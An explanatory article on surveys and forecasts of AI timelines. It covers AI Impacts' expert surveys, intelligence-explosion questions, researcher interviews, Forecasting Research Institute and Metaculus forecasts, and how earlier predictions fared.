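The surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The tasks include physical work. Respondents judge what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and assume that science continues without major disruption. A separate group of respondents estimates when machines will be able to do every occupation.

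| Answers collected | Respondents | Even chance of doing every task by | Even chance of doing every occupation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey to which everyone with a paper at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015 was invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) extended the survey to six conferences and journals. The newest figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), published by the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

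Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. Each of these dates is the year in which that average reaches 50 per cent, not the answer of a typical researcher. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

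In an extreme case, a couple of answers can move the date by decades. If 51 of 100 researchers are sure that the machines will arrive by 2035 and 49 are sure they won't arrive before 2100, the average probability passes 50 per cent by 2035. If two of the 51 change sides, it doesn't pass 50 per cent until at least 2100. Real answers are spread much more evenly, so the date moves less abruptly.

Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), which reports an earlier survey, notes that predictions about AI tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. The AI Impacts surveys depart from that pattern, with the predicted wait falling from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that researchers were adjusting too slowly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) argues that anyone who can guess which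 way they will next revise a forecast should revise it now.

### How the wording moves the date

In every edition of the survey, the date for machines doing every occupation has been 56 to 104 years later than the date for every task. Grace and colleagues don't know why, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues undisturbed. Those asked about occupations first consider four particular jobs, which may bring obstacles to mind, and some may forecast adoption despite the instructions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not be thinking carefully.

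One of the four jobs is AI researcher. In 2016, the median estimates for automating it ranged from 80 years among people who had studied in Europe to 124 years among those who had studied in North America, or 2096 to 2140. The same survey's estimate for automating every task was earlier, 2061, even though those tasks include the ones that make up AI research. In 2023, AI Impacts asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and they most often named one in computing or mathematics.

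Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year by which a milestone will have a 50 per cent chance of being reached, and the other half for the chance of reaching it by a given year. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years for machines that can do every task, and the second group's implied 34. The choice of question moves the date more than all the AI progress between 2016 and 2023 did. AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

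### The question about an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts also asks some respondents how likely they think it is that an argument for an intelligence explosion is "broadly correct". The argument is that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technology in general, including AI itself, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The 2023 figures are from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

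| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 (232 answers) | 2023 (299 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100 per cent) | 12 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Likely (61–80 per cent) | 17 per cent | 20 per cent |
| About even (41–60 per cent) | 21 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Unlikely (21–40 per cent) | 24 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Quite unlikely (0–20 per cent) | 26 per cent | 23 per cent |

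In 2023, 53 per cent of respondents thought the argument had at least an about even chance of being correct, up from 50 per cent in 2016. With samples this small, the rise could easily be due to chance. The 53 per cent includes everyone who chose "about even", some of whom may have meant a 41 per cent chance. Only 29 per cent clearly thought the argument more likely right than wrong.

The argument is that the loop "could" have this effect, so people can agree with it and still doubt that an explosion will happen. Two other questions are more directly about what follows once machines can do every task. The median estimate of the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology, for example by a factor of ten, was 20 per cent within two years of that point and 80 per cent within thirty. For machines becoming vastly better than people at all professions, the median estimate was 10 per cent within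 two years and 60 per cent within thirty.

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their estimated date for machines that can do every task 14 years earlier, but their answers about how fast progress would be after that barely changed.

The survey gives no date for an explosion, but its answers allow a rough estimate. An even chance of such machines by 2047, multiplied by a 20 per cent chance of a speed-up within two years of their arrival, gives at least a 10 per cent chance of an explosion by 2049. The same calculation with the survey's thirty-year answer gives at least 40 per cent by 2077. These estimates combine medians from different people and leave out explosions that begin earlier, with AI that can do AI research but can't yet do every physical job.

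### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys reveal little about why respondents answer as they do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But in 16 interviews researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth, and in 11 they mentioned compute as a possible limit. Fifteen researchers distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

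Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Some participants said that academics risk their reputation or funding if they discuss an intelligence explosion, while company researchers said their leaders encourage such discussions.

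The study doesn't give a median date, but one company researcher guessed that AI needed about five more doublings of its time horizon to complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. Five doublings from August 2025 would end in April 2027 at four months per doubling, or in mid-2028 at seven months.

The sample can't show how common any of these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 took part, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. They also used Claude to sort some of the answers into categories.

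### A forecasting panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. In the survey it ran in April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

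In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

The experts' estimates therefore imply a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, which is the 80 per cent chance that it happens at all multiplied by the 50 per cent chance that, if it does, it happens by then. If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it does not reach 50 per cent until about 2057.

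The panellists were also predicting what other panellists will say. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *Introducing LEAP* that it had to reword an earlier result because it had presented a forecast of panellists' opinions as an ordinary probability. A panel slow to agree that AGI exists would make the date later even if the technology arrived when expected.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later, had much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. To meet the second question's criteria, an AI system must also have some physical ability, including assembling a model car. Both medians predate METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

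### Who answers, and when

The response rate to AI Impacts' surveys of researchers fell from 21 per cent in 2016 to 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024. In 2016, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents, who had more citations and had been in the field longer. Neither trait predicted the dates that respondents gave, so the missing replies probably did little to skew the results. The dates varied far more with where respondents had studied. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines that can do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected them in 74.

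The newest edition probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. If company researchers generally expect faster progress, as the interviews suggest, the survey's date is later than the one the whole field would give. Sampling can also bias a survey toward early dates. Walsh (2017) notes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that the largest group in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 of 170 people, came from a conference on building general intelligence. Only 29 of the 170 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

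Changes in who answers a survey can also look like changes of opinion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019 whose respondents gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060, close to the 2016 result. But a small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, a shift that was not statistically significant.

The newest answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Over those 21 months, the longest time horizon METR had measured grew more than twentyfold.

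### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some of the milestones in the surveys have now been reached or missed.

| Milestone | Year of survey | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Robots were still slower |
| Write a history essay that would get a high grade at secondary school | 2016 | 2026 | Language models could do this by 2023 |
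| Routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2016 | 2059 | AI was producing many new results by October 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Claude and a mathematician reportedly proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026 |

Researchers expected robots too early and mathematics far too late. The Riemann Hypothesis is an imperfect match because a mathematician worked with Claude, but the forecast, made three years earlier, was still off by more than twenty years. Automating AI research depends more on abilities like those used in mathematics than on those used to fold laundry, so the surveys' dates for it could also be much too late, though four milestones are too few to establish a rule.

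The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated near-term progress. The institute asked the panel to predict the longest time horizon at 80 per cent reliability that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

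The same experts gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same odds for 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. That would take less than six months if the horizon doubles every four months, and less than ten if it doubles every seven. The experts' date would be right only if progress slowed sharply.

Forecasters' short-term accuracy has not yet shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted the events of 2025 slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter for research or the economy.

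### Why 2042 and 2027 can both be right

The forecasts in this table have different central dates partly because they are about different events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI can take over all of AI research | No deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply, including physical ones | No major disruption to science | 2042 |
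| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals at desk work | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |

An AI could do all of AI research without being able to wire a house. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave an even chance that a machine could install the wiring in a new home by 2040. Someone could therefore accept both 2027 for an automated AI researcher and 2042 for an AI that can do every task, but they would have to believe that automated AI research would need about 15 years to produce capable, cheap robots. This is possible if the software feedback loop dies out or if factories and physical experiments slow progress. Most people who expect a fast intelligence explosion would reject such a long delay.

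Researchers given the same definition disagree about whether the event has already happened. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would be able to help create better versions of itself with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26 per cent said it already could, 21 per cent expected it within two years, and 35 per cent thought it would take between 3 and 25 years.

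Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the survey respondents' dates and the modellers'. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI could replicate a high-quality machine learning paper by 2035, and research and write one by 2042. Neither task requires a robot, and an AI that could take over all of AI research would have to do both. On these tasks, the survey respondents and the AI Futures forecasters disagreed about nearly the same event, although the respondents answered a year before OpenAI released the first reasoning models.
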